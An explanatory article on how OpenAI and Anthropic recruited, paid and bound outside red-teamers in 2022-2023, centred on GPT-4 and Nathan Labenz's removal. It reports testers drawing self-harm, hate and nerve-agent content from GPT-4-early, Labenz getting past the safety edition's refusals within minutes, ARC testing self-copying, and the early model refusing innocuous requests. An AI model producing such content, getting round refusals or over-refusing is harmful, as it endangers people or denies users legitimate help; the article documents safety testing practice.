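# How outside experts were recruited, paid and bound to test AI models in 2022 and 2023

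## Who the outside testers were and what is known about their terms

In 2022 and 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) companies began to ask people outside their staff to look for dangerous or harmful behaviour in new models before release. The best-known cases come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic. Some testers were researchers whom a company had approached because of their field. Others worked for specialist organisations, took short paid tasks online, or entered a public contest. Their pay, their confidentiality terms, the version of the model they saw and the length of their access varied between exercises.

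Most of the public information about the testers' terms concerns the testing of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

### Red teaming and related terms

Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system by probing it as an adversary would. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, testing and safeguards at release, defines the term similarly, but OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it used the term loosely. Its testers also did stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unusual cases where a system fails. OpenAI called all of this red teaming, partly because it had used that term with the testers. It wrote that it was working towards clearer terms, especially to avoid giving false assurance.

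OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, still defined red teaming broadly, including harm that arises from ordinary, well-meant inputs. It distinguished between internal red teaming by a company's own staff, external red teaming, and automated red teaming, in which AI models generate the attacks. The earliest efforts relied mainly on people, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

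An external red-teamer is a person outside the company who tests its model at the company's invitation. The term excludes people who buy access to a finished product and publish its faults, and auditors who check a company against rules set by others. When OpenAI (2023) announced its Red Teaming Network, it described the network as a complement to such audits. Red teaming can show that a model will produce a harmful answer, but it is a poor way to measure risk because it does not by itself show how often the model would do so or how severe the harm would be. OpenAI acknowledged this limit to the standards agency.

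### How developers made a chatbot

The version of a model that testers saw affected what they could find, because of how companies built chatbots at the time. OpenAI described two stages of training.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of internet text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. It may answer a question, but it may just as easily add a second question or write the rest of an imagined forum thread. OpenAI reported that its outside experts found the base version of GPT-4 hard to use effectively.

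The second stage, fine-tuning, trains a finished model further on selected data to change its behaviour. OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers wrote examples of good replies, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers also ranked several outputs for the same input from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much the average trainer would like an output. OpenAI then used those predictions as scores and trained the chatbot further to favour outputs that scored well.

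This procedure doesn't teach a chatbot to refuse requests unless the people running it ask for refusals. If trainers rank a reply highly because it does what the user wanted, the model gets better at doing what users want, and the internet text from the first stage contains plenty about poisons, malware and abuse. So OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain classes of request. It also used GPT-4 as a classifier that compared replies with a written rubric and supplied an additional reward, for instance when the model refused a harmful request.

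A model version is one saved state of a model during development. Testers may see several versions but never the one that the company releases. OpenAI named two versions in the card. GPT-4-early was trained to follow instructions and had minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch, released in March 2023, had added safety measures. Testers who deliberately probed GPT-4-early could get it to encourage self-harm and to produce hateful material and content useful for planning attacks. OpenAI also found GPT-4-early overcautious in some ways, because it refused innocuous requests and hedged too much.

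OpenAI calls the added safety measures mitigations. These are changes to the model or the product meant to reduce risks that testing found, such as refusal training and monitoring of users' accounts. OpenAI cautioned that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while the capabilities from the first stage of training remain latent. This is the main argument for giving outsiders an early version, because a tester who sees only refusals learns much more about the mitigations than about what the model could do without them.

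Testers usually had black-box access, so they could send inputs and read outputs but could not see or change the model's internals. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions three routes that OpenAI has offered: a programming interface, the product that customers would use, and a special platform for collecting feedback. All three give black-box access in their basic form.

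### Four kinds of outside tester

Individual experts are people whom a company recruits one by one for what they know. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. It used "expert" to cover lived experience as well as domain knowledge. The testers whom the Financial Times interviewed included a professor of chemical engineering, an English instructor at a Californian community college and a lawyer from Nairobi (Murgia, *OpenAI's red team*, 2023).

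A testing organisation is an outside institution that tests a model with its own staff and methods. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team was called ARC Evals, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, is another example. Testing organisations are not always easy to distinguish from individual experts. OpenAI described ARC's access as part of its expert red teaming, and many of the individuals who tested GPT-4 held posts at universities or research institutes. The difference is that the GPT-4 system card presents ARC's findings as those of an organisation, while the individuals are listed under their own names.

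Crowdworkers find short paid tasks through an online labour platform and do not need expertise in the subject. Anthropic used them for a study it published in 2022. A company that hires them can collect a great many attempts to make a model misbehave, but it cannot expect them to judge whether a synthesis route for a toxin would work.

Contest entrants put themselves forward. Ahmad and colleagues note that red teaming can also take place in public, for prizes or as a challenge, and cite a contest that Twitter ran in 2021 to find bias in its algorithms. The large contest from this period took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

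Several other groups helped to prepare these models but fit none of the four descriptions. OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up competition between AI developers, a question more about the market than about flaws in the model. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, the company also gave ordinary users early access to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and learned from how they used it. The labellers who produced training data for GPT-4 are the hardest to classify, because some of them tried to get around the model's intended behaviour, much as a red-teamer would, but OpenAI wanted their rankings for training and did not present the labellers as outside assessors.

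### The exercises in order of date

- February 2022: OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to test DALL·E 2, an image generator, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022).
- 2022 (date of publication): Anthropic published its study of crowdworkers who tried to draw harmful output from language models.
- August 2022 to March 2023: more than 50 outside experts, and ARC as an organisation, tested versions of GPT-4.
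- July 2023 (date of the report): Anthropic's testing of its models for biosecurity risks became public.
- August 2023: contestants at DEF CON competed to find flaws in language models.
- September 2023: OpenAI invited applications to its Red Teaming Network, on the 19th according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023).
- Autumn 2023: OpenAI published the findings of expert red-teamers on GPT-4V.
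- October 2023: OpenAI described external expert testing of a new image generator in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), dated the 3rd.

Unlike the other entries, the Red Teaming Network was an arrangement for future exercises. It was a standing pool, a list of approved outside testers whom OpenAI could call on repeatedly. Earlier, OpenAI had chosen testers afresh before each major release.

Ahmad and colleagues date OpenAI's external red teaming of frontier models from the launch of DALL·E 2, though the company had made preliminary risk assessments for two earlier systems, the text generator GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. The order of testing and release changed at about the same time. Scholars had examined GPT-3 for bias while selected companies were already using it commercially. When a Vox reporter asked about this in 2021, Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy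 team, said that the strategy so far had been to do both in parallel and that perhaps it should change. Invited researchers tested DALL·E 2 before the first users had access, and OpenAI took their advice to restrict the initial release to people it trusted.

OpenAI accounts for five of the eight entries, which reflects how much the company published as well as how much testing it commissioned. The list is therefore not good evidence that other developers did little testing.

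### The evidence and its gaps

A system card is a company's account of its own product and calls for some care, but the GPT-4 card is good evidence on several points because OpenAI volunteered unflattering facts. The company wrote that its choice of testers leaned towards people with advanced education or industry experience and people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that universities and AI firms already worried about. It also warned that the card's examples of model output were cherry-picked to illustrate particular harms, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often the testers succeeded.

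The card gives much less detail about pay. OpenAI stated in a footnote that the annotators who label its training data receive a market wage and may opt out of tasks they find unpleasant, but it gave no rate of pay for the experts. Later guidance from OpenAI staff, by Ahmad and colleagues, lists what a developer might disclose about an exercise: the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. The list omits pay and confidentiality, although the paper elsewhere recommends fair compensation as a protection for testers who have to handle disturbing material.

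OpenAI names 41 testers in the card's acknowledgements and states that taking part was not an endorsement of its plans or policies. The company counted more than 50 experts, so at least ten are not named. It did not explain the difference. Some people may have preferred anonymity or worked under an organisation's name.

The main source on pay and hours is the Financial Times. Murgia, its reporter, interviewed more than a dozen members of the GPT-4 group and reported that most of them received about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours of testing each. These figures come from interviews and apply only to GPT-4. The 14 interviewees identified are all among the 41 people OpenAI named, so the article does not cover the experts who stayed anonymous. It also does not mention nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid the signer to reveal specified information.

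Testers' own accounts can fill in some of this. Several of the people Murgia interviewed described what they had tried and what the model produced. One of them, Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video company Waymark, later gave a longer public account. Testers can report things that a company does not want to publish, such as how much guidance they received and how staff responded to bad news. But each account is one person's experience of an exercise that involved more than 50 people, who may not all have had the same arrangement.

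OpenAI's 2024 papers describe external red teaming in general, drawing on every exercise since DALL·E 2, and often do not specify which exercises used which practices. For example, a form for recording findings that was routine by 2024 may not have existed in August 2022.

The largest gap in what is known concerns the contracts. The plainest public statement of terms from these years is on OpenAI's page for the Red Teaming Network, which says members would be paid for their time on projects and would work under an NDA. The page is a summary for applicants and gives no rate of pay or contract wording. It dates from six months after the release of GPT-4, so it does not show what the earlier testers signed. Neither the GPT-4 card nor Murgia's article reproduces a contract, and it is unclear whether any tester's agreement from 2022 or 2023 is public. Without the text of an agreement, it is impossible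 to check how long a tester had to stay silent, what the tester had to keep secret, or whether there was an exception for someone who believed that a model was unsafe.

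## How individual experts were found, chosen and paid

OpenAI invited the 23 researchers who tested its image generator, DALL·E 2, and Vox mentioned neither an application process nor a fee. OpenAI also hand-picked the first users. When Vox published its article, only about 400 people had access. They were OpenAI employees and board members, academics, and creative professionals, and none of them could use DALL·E 2 commercially.

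Ahmad and colleagues wrote that OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour when it recruited testers for GPT-4. For DALL·E 3, the later image generator, it cared more about experience with misinformation and bias in pictures. An image generator can produce a misleading photograph or a demeaning stereotype, and a person with the right background can usually see the problem by looking. A language model can also propose a chemical synthesis or a piece of attack code, which most people can't assess.

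### Recruiting by field

OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training the model. It first had people test the subjects it thought carried the most risk, then adjusted as results came in. OpenAI said it chose the subjects partly based on harms seen in earlier AI systems and growing interest from users. It then contacted researchers and industry professionals, mainly in 13 fields. These included chemistry, law, fairness, disinformation, biological risk, economics, human-computer interaction, industry trust and safety, and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

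By 2024 OpenAI had turned this into general advice. Ahmad and colleagues recommended that a company's staff set the first priorities, because they know the early test results and what the model is expected to be able to do. Each area of testing should ideally come with a question about who might cause what harm to whom. The outside testers can then refine the question or add areas that the staff missed.

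*'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023), an article on the news site Sifted, reported that OpenAI approached Paul Röttger in the autumn of 2022. Röttger was a doctoral student at Oxford working on online hate speech, and had co-founded Rewire, a company with an AI tool for detecting toxic content. As a tester, he tried to make GPT-4 produce the kind of text that Rewire's tool was built to detect, such as a recruitment message for al-Qaeda. Andrew White, the chemical engineering professor in the group, worked on computational chemistry and drug design. He used GPT-4 to propose a new nerve agent.

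Matching people to subjects in this way makes sense because language models make things up, and the better they write, the harder it is for a layperson to notice. A chemist can tell whether a suggested compound is plausible, but an English instructor can't, and might report nonsense as dangerous or overlook a dangerous answer that would work.

OpenAI's method of choosing experts was somewhat circular. It listed risks based partly on what researchers had already found, then chose people because they had studied those risks. A kind of harm that nobody had yet studied would have had no expert to recruit. Open-ended testing helps with this, since a lawyer can find a problem unrelated to law, but such discoveries depend on luck.

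### A customer who asked to join

Nathan Labenz became a red teamer by a different route. He co-founded Waymark, whose software makes short video advertisements, and had recently stepped down as its chief executive to work on AI full time. He first told his story about two weeks after GPT-4's release, in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast he co-hosts. His November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, covers the same events but is more critical of OpenAI.

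Waymark had been an OpenAI customer for at least a year. In early 2022 it had signed up for an OpenAI Innovation License, which cost a couple of thousand dollars a month and came with an account manager and some engineering help. Labenz sent OpenAI a lot of feedback. In late August 2022 OpenAI emailed him access to a commercial preview of a new model under a code name, and he soon guessed that it was GPT-4. In the email, OpenAI encouraged customers to try new features and products, and the guidance Labenz quoted from it included no request to look for dangers.

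Within two weeks, Labenz was telling OpenAI's staff that he expected GPT-4 to transform the economy. He had also written a program, with the model's help, in which GPT-4 could split a goal into parts and pass them to other copies of itself. This led him to ask what the company was doing about safety. Staff told him that a red team existed and that he could join its channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, since he already had access to the model. By his account, joining involved no other steps.

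OpenAI's description of its recruiting in the system card does not fit Labenz, though it may be accurate for most of the group. He had no research record in any of the 13 fields, but he had a great deal of free time and knew as a customer what earlier models could and couldn't do. To get around his lack of expertise, he re-enacted his own past consultations with a doctor, a dentist and an immigration lawyer, typing in what he had told them and comparing GPT-4's answers with the advice they had given him.

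Labenz was not impressed by the group he had joined. By his account, only half of its members took an active part, and most had little or no skill in prompt engineering, which means wording inputs to get the best performance from a model. He thought they often underestimated GPT-4 because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step before it answered. This is one tester's opinion, and he knew the others mostly through a Slack channel. But it is plausible, because ChatGPT did not yet exist in August 2022 and few chemists or lawyers had reason to be practised with language models.

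Company employees may have the opposite problem. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says staff testers are likely to understand how models work but may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, which their employers do not ask for or reward. A developer who wants both kinds of knowledge would probably have to pair people from the two groups or teach one group what the other knows.

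### How many people tested GPT-4

OpenAI counted more than 50 experts, while Labenz remembered about 30 participants. In comments on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, the AI safety researcher Rachel Freedman recalled a small programme before GPT-4's release with "just 5-10 researchers", but marked the number as a guess (*All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*). OpenAI had not advertised the programme, and participants had to keep its existence secret.

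The numbers may well all be right, because they probably cover different periods. Labenz's figure covers roughly September and October 2022, when he was in the Slack channel. OpenAI's covers everyone it engaged up to the release in March 2023. OpenAI had only begun recruiting in August and approached Röttger in the autumn, so the group was still growing during the weeks Labenz described. A rise from 30 to more than 50 over the following months would not be surprising.

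The number of testers can depend heavily on the period counted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, testing of GPT-4o, a later model that could hold spoken conversations, ran in phases, and 65 testers worked in the fourth phase alone. A participant who remembered one phase and a company that reported the total could easily give different numbers.

Dates alone cannot explain why Freedman's figure is so low. She may have been in a subgroup that saw little of the others, or in a separate programme for safety researchers; it is unclear from her comments which. The larger exercise did include smaller groups. Labenz worked briefly with the Alignment Research Center, which was running its own tests, and said he had come too late to take much part in its project. Someone who had contact only with a group of that size might reasonably have thought it was the whole programme.

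"More than 50" is therefore the best figure for the total, though it is a count of people and doesn't measure effort. Murgia reported that the experts each worked 10 to 40 hours over several months. Someone who worked ten hours between September and February would have been absent from the Slack channel on most days, and Labenz, who was working on little else, might have considered that person not engaged.

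### Who was missing

OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4 testers were mostly well-educated or experienced professionals with Western ties. It explained this partly by saying that it had chosen people for their previous research or experience in the risk areas, and such people tend to have degrees and professional experience. OpenAI thought this bias had probably affected how testers interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour.

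Of the 14 testers listed in the Financial Times, ten were based in the United States, including one listed under both the US and Iran. Three worked in Europe and one in Kenya. None worked in Latin America or in South or East Asia. Ten of the 14 were listed with a university or college. Two were from Carnegie Mellon University, and two others, a professor and a junior researcher, were from the same AI institute in Valencia. These pairs may reflect referrals, though neither OpenAI nor the newspaper described any. The sample is small and includes only people who were willing to talk to a reporter.

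Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester, according to Murgia. His main complaint was about tone. He said the model at one point acted "like a white person talking to me", and it gave prejudiced answers to questions about particular groups. One African tester could not reveal much about how the model would treat people across a continent. Roya Pakzad, who runs a technology and human rights non-profit, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi. She found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers, a comparison that a team that spoke only English could not have made.

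Maarten Sap's testing shows that personal background can help even a tester with academic credentials. Sap, who is queer and specializes in toxic language at Carnegie Mellon, tried hard to get GPT-4 to talk him into conversion therapy. He sometimes posed as a religious person or someone from the American South, but the model resisted. OpenAI said that "expert" included this kind of lived experience, but it selected testers mainly on professional record, so it got such experience only when a researcher happened to have it.

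*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) raises a broader form of this concern, arguing that testers' identities and the organisations around them may influence AI systems in subtle and unexpected ways. If a developer trains a model to avoid the outputs that testers marked as harmful, the product reflects both the testers' sense of what is harmful and what they failed to notice.

Aviv Ovadya, a GPT-4 tester who studied the effects of AI on society and democracy at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, proposed a different way of choosing people. He favoured assemblies of citizens, picked at random and paid for their time, who would learn about a product, discuss it and make recommendations to the company. Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* reported that the European Union had used a similar process and that Meta, on Ovadya's advice, had run small pilots in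 five countries about climate misinformation. Twitter had agreed to try something similar, but then laid off almost everyone who was working on it with him.

Random selection would address the bias in who gets asked, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model can help design a nerve agent, because a random sample of the public contains hardly any chemists. Experts can establish what a model can do, while a representative group has a better claim to judge which of its answers people should have to tolerate.

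OpenAI began to recruit more broadly within a year, with an open call in September 2023 that prioritised geographic as well as professional variety. By early 2025 Anthropic had gone further, inviting 405 people to attack a system for blocking jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. It found most of them through a public page on its website, where applicants described their experience with jailbreaks and answered open-ended questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's own models, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest-scoring applicants.

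Anthropic's procedure selected for the skill that Labenz had found lacking in 2022. People could also get in without a university post or a contact at the company. The procedure suited the task, since breaking through a safeguard takes persistence and ingenuity more than knowledge of a field. But asking about past jailbreaks will favour people who already spend their time on them, and a language model that grades written answers may be biased in ways that nobody has checked.

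People who do this work for a living or for a degree remain a narrow group in other respects. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries, all of whom had a background in computer science and 15 of whom were doctoral students. The study also traced 107 red-teaming datasets and code collections, of which 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities and companies together, and 19 from companies alone. The interviews probably overstate the academic share, because only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited accepted. Even so, none of the 22 was a lawyer, nurse or linguist, which is a striking contrast with OpenAI's list of fields from 2022.

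### What OpenAI paid

Most of Murgia's interviewees received about $100 an hour. At that rate, a tester would earn $1,000 to $4,000 for 10 to 40 hours of work. If OpenAI had paid 50 testers at that rate, it would have spent $50,000 to $200,000 for 500 to 2,000 hours of testing.

This is a rough estimate. The group had more than 50 members, which would raise the total, but not everyone received the standard rate and at least one person received nothing, which would lower it. The total may also be too high because people who agree to talk to a newspaper about their testing may have spent more time on it than the rest. The estimate excludes any company spending on organisations such as the Alignment Research Center, on its own staff and on running the model.

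Other sources also suggest that OpenAI paid its experts, but they give no amounts. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* describes White, a professor there, as paid by OpenAI to try to make GPT-4 do something bad. Smith wrote that OpenAI had "hired" experts in law and chemistry.

Labenz tested GPT-4 without pay for two months, working 80 hours a week by his own estimate. He later heard that others had received $100 an hour, perhaps up to a limit. Nobody at OpenAI had mentioned payment to him, and he had never asked.

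Eight weeks at 80 hours a week is 640 hours, 16 times the longest stint the Financial Times reported for any expert. At the going rate, that would have cost OpenAI $64,000, more than the lower estimate for all 50 testers. The newspaper interviewed Labenz, so its range of 10 to 40 hours cannot hold for every member of the group. The range may cover only the hours OpenAI paid for. A limit of 40 paid hours would fit both accounts, but nobody has confirmed one. Labenz's total is also from memory and includes the first weeks, when he was still testing as a customer.

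Labenz went unpaid, probably because he had asked to join. OpenAI approached most experts for help, and such requests normally come with a fee, but Labenz was already using the model and needed no persuading. Waymark may even have been paying OpenAI. If its licence was still running that autumn, the company paid around $4,000 over the two months, about as much as the busiest of the paid experts would have earned.

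For a company of OpenAI's means, $200,000 is not much to spend on outside advice about its most important product. Yet Ahmad and colleagues called this form of red teaming resource-intensive, in both operational time and money, and warned that organisations with fewer resources might not manage it at scale. If the GPT-4 figures are typical, the experts' fees are unlikely to have been the main obstacle. The company also has to find the testers, give them access, read what they send in and decide what to do about it. To get more out of the expense, OpenAI advised turning testers' prompts into automated tests that staff can run again on later models.

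### Pay and independence

OpenAI says it uses outside experts partly because they are independent. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that independent experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. A tester paid by the company has such a conflict, at least in appearance.

The fee seems to have been a weak source of influence. A few thousand dollars would rarely be enough to make a professor or a lawyer write a dishonest report, though it means more to a doctoral student, and the group included some. White accepted OpenAI's money but still told the Financial Times, a month after the release, that there was a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry with the model. Several other testers voiced worries in the same article, for instance about plug-ins, which connect the chatbot to outside services. Many also said that OpenAI had made a rigorous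 assessment, and outsiders can't tell whether the fee affected that judgement.

Labenz was unpaid, but he still depended on OpenAI. His company built its product on OpenAI's models and was about to be featured on OpenAI's website as an early adopter, a relationship worth far more to him than any hourly fee. He admitted in his essay that he had kept parts of his story quiet until November 2023, partly because he worried about damaging that relationship and partly because he did not want to advertise criminal uses of GPT-4.

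Paid and unpaid testers both depend on companies for access. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that outsiders have to negotiate with a company before they can examine an unreleased model, and that whether anything useful comes of their findings depends on the company's goodwill. The company also decides whom to invite and invite back, so testers who hope to see the next model have a reason to be tactful about the current one, whatever they are paid.

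Refusing payment would also limit who could take part. Labenz could work unpaid for two months because he had just given up running his company. Most people can't do that, so volunteers would mostly be people with private means, an employer who allowed it or a business interest in the model. Gollo worked at a law firm and Pakzad ran a small non-profit. If OpenAI wanted more testers like them, it had to pay for their time. Some of the work was also unpleasant, as Röttger's prompts included requests for advice on self-harm and suicide.

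A more thorough remedy would be to give outsiders resources that do not come from the company under test. Before the GPT-4 exercise began, researchers at Anthropic had proposed that governments build national research clouds to give academics cheap or free computing power, according to Vox. Vox's reporter argued that academics could act as a counterweight because they have no commercial reason to release a model quickly. Public computing power would let researchers study their own models or ones that anyone can download, but it would not have given them access to GPT-4 in 2022, which only OpenAI could grant.

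### Early access as a reward

For some testers, using GPT-4 months before the public could was probably worth more than the money. Labenz described early and exclusive access to such technology as thrilling, and said he could understand how people might pursue that feeling further than was prudent. On his first night with the model, he stayed up for hours trying one task after another.

Early access also had practical advantages. Labenz was a founder of Waymark, a company that sells AI-made video, and one of the first things he asked GPT-4 to do was write a script for a Waymark video from instructions alone, with no examples to copy. GPT-4 could do it, and no earlier model had come close. From late August 2022, he knew that a model able to write Waymark's scripts existed and could plan for it, while competitors outside the preview had to guess.

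Researchers stood to gain in a similar way. During his two months of testing, Labenz found at least two new papers that reported tasks AI could not do. In his quick, limited tests, GPT-4 performed those tasks at about human level. A scientist with the same access would have known which research questions were about to become obsolete. Secrecy limited what testers could publish before the release, but such a scientist could still have prepared work on the new model while others were writing about its predecessors.

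In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues listed "picking early winners" among the risks of red teaming. They wrote that testers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. This risk is hard to separate from how OpenAI recruited, because it looked for people already active in a field, who are best placed to benefit from seeing a new model first. A chemist with no interest in AI would gain little from early access but would probably also be a less useful tester.

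The selection bias makes the unfairness worse, because when most testers come from well-known institutions in a few rich countries, the head start goes to people who already had advantages. Recruiting more widely would give more people that head start, but it would not help the researchers and companies still left out, and each additional tester makes it harder to keep an unreleased model secret.

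Labenz's case also shows that the problem extends beyond red teams. He got his head start before he joined one, because OpenAI had given him the model as a customer. Companies have commercial reasons to offer previews to favoured clients, and a rule that applied only to safety testers would not cover those previews. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that the issue needs to be addressed to keep the process fair, but did not propose how.

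## Confidentiality agreements and the removal of a GPT-4 tester

Early access to GPT-4 was so valuable partly because hardly anyone else knew the model existed, and OpenAI used contracts to keep it secret. Freedman wrote that testers in her programme had to sign an NDA covering the programme's existence, and that OpenAI had since released them from it. Her impression was that the company wanted to hide GPT-4 itself. She added that the secrecy left her with no proof beyond her word.

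An agreement to keep the whole programme secret restricts a tester far more than a promise not to publish findings. A chemist who may say that she is testing a model for OpenAI can ask a colleague for general advice. If she has to hide the programme, she can't ask, and she can't find out whether other testers share her worries unless OpenAI has introduced her to them.

Sherwood News interviewed four OpenAI testers in 2024 for *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, which reports that red-teamers usually sign NDAs covering certain specifics of the vulnerabilities they observe. These terms are narrower than the ones Freedman described, but both descriptions may be right. A company can hide a programme only until it announces the product, but it may want to keep a working attack secret for much longer.

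### When the GPT-4 testers could talk

OpenAI itself made the programme public in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 and named many of the testers in the system card. After that, an agreement to keep the programme secret no longer served a purpose.

Testers began giving interviews almost at once. Aviv Ovadya told Marketplace in the month of the launch that this kind of testing needed to go further. Labenz talked about his experience on The Cognitive Revolution two weeks after the release. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023), published on 30 March, covered testers with expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Murgia's interviews appeared in mid-April.

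They also gave details of their work. White spoke about his nerve-agent test, and Labenz recounted how readily the early model had answered a question about killing as many people as possible. OpenAI had therefore either released these testers from their agreements around the launch or decided not to enforce the agreements. Freedman's comment suggests that OpenAI released them, though she didn't say when. A tester who joined in August 2022 would have had to keep quiet for about seven months.

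Testers of later models may have had less freedom. Two of the people who talked to Sherwood News asked to remain anonymous because of their NDAs. The article does not make clear whether either had worked on the original GPT-4, but one tester described work on GPT-4o, which was already on the market. A product's release evidently did not end every tester's confidentiality obligations, and OpenAI warned applicants on its Red Teaming Network page in 2023 that projects might stay confidential indefinitely.

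### How Labenz lost his place

The best-known dispute over confidentiality in the GPT-4 exercise involved Labenz, an unpaid member of the red team who had joined from a customer preview. He described it in November 2023 in his essay and on his podcast, and a few days later in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit that produces a podcast.

The first version of GPT-4 that he tested would do almost anything a user asked. He asked staff whether OpenAI planned to release it in that state, and they said that it did not and that the release was some way off. When he asked about a timeline, they said they had not set one. He also asked whether the company had set any conditions that the model had to meet before launch, and they said they couldn't share such details.

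Labenz was more worried about GPT-4's successor than about GPT-4 itself, which he thought was too limited to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He eventually told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's launch. But OpenAI was producing a new model about every 18 months, and he thought the models' power was growing much faster than the company's ability to control them. Staff assured him that they had a plan for this but could not tell him anything about it.

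Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version it called the safety edition and told them to expect it to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. Labenz got around the refusals within minutes, using tricks he considered elementary. He had plenty of screenshots, but when he reported the problem, staff couldn't reproduce it and asked whether he was sure he had used the new version. The exchange made him doubt how serious the company was about safety and whether its methods worked.

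He started to put these doubts into his reports and asked again about OpenAI's plans. He stressed that he wanted to know only whether a reasonable plan existed, not what training techniques were used or how large the model was, a subject of wild speculation at the time. Staff told him, in what he described as a friendly and professional way, that the question was outside the programme's scope.

Labenz then warned the staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone beyond their team, though he had not decided whether that person would be inside or outside OpenAI. As he remembers it, they neither forbade nor approved this.

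Labenz first consulted a few friends in AI safety research, some of whom had influence in the field. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do, so he gave them one. He could be fairly precise because he had bent another of the programme's rules. OpenAI had told testers not to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Labenz had typed in benchmark questions one by one instead of running them with a script, so he knew roughly how GPT-4 compared with published results.

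His friends agreed that the gap between capability and control was worrying. Nearly all advised him to approach the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI rather than go public. They put him in touch with a board member, whom he has never named.

Labenz spoke with the board member around the end of October 2022, at the end of his two months of testing. He had expected to compare notes with someone who knew the model well. She had seen a demonstration and heard that GPT-4 was good, but she had not used it. She was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Labenz urged her to try the model herself and to find out whether OpenAI's safety measures were keeping up. She thanked him and promised to look into it.

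Soon afterwards the staff who ran the red team invited Labenz to a video call. They said they had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI, that this was not appropriate, and that his participation was over. Labenz protested that he had acted responsibly, since he had posted nothing online and had not gone to the press. He later worked out that he had been reported by another tester, one of the people he had asked for advice.

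The board member made enquiries. According to Nathan Labenz's essay, OpenAI's team told her that he could not be trusted. She then wrote to him that she had learned he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally from then on.

### What he did afterwards

Labenz considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress. He decided to wait, reasoning that he could always tell the story later, and OpenAI's behaviour over the following months made him less inclined to tell it.

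A few weeks after Labenz's removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. Labenz tried his old red-team prompts on it the same day. People soon found many ways around its safeguards, but they held up far better than the safety edition's had. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was trying out its safety methods on a less capable model first. He emailed the team to say he was pleased, and they replied that more was on the way.

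Labenz also wrote to OpenAI urging it to tell its testers more, because showing people alarming behaviour and telling them nothing was bad for their mental health and might radicalise some of them. If the company disliked his consulting a few expert friends, he argued, it was taking an unnecessary risk that a future tester would do something worse. OpenAI acknowledged the point and told him it had learned a lot from this first exercise and would do some things differently. Labenz thought his conversations with the company were considerably better after it removed him.

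In August 2023 he wrote to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he could hardly imagine a better state of affairs among the leading AI companies. In the interview that November he said OpenAI's effort had looked possibly negligent to him in 2022, but he no longer thought so. He had since learned that Microsoft was also studying GPT-4 in depth. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling much more capable AI, and had joined other developers in committing to independent testing before release. He added that a reasonable effort might still not be adequate.

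In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he said it was still plausible that OpenAI's leaders were sincerely trying their best. He also said that outside pressure had worked and that people should keep applying it.

### How reliable his account is

Everything known about the removal comes from Labenz. He has kept the other people involved anonymous, so what OpenAI's staff and the board member said is known only as he remembers or paraphrases it. He has admitted that his memory of the board conversation may have become distorted because he has gone over it so often.

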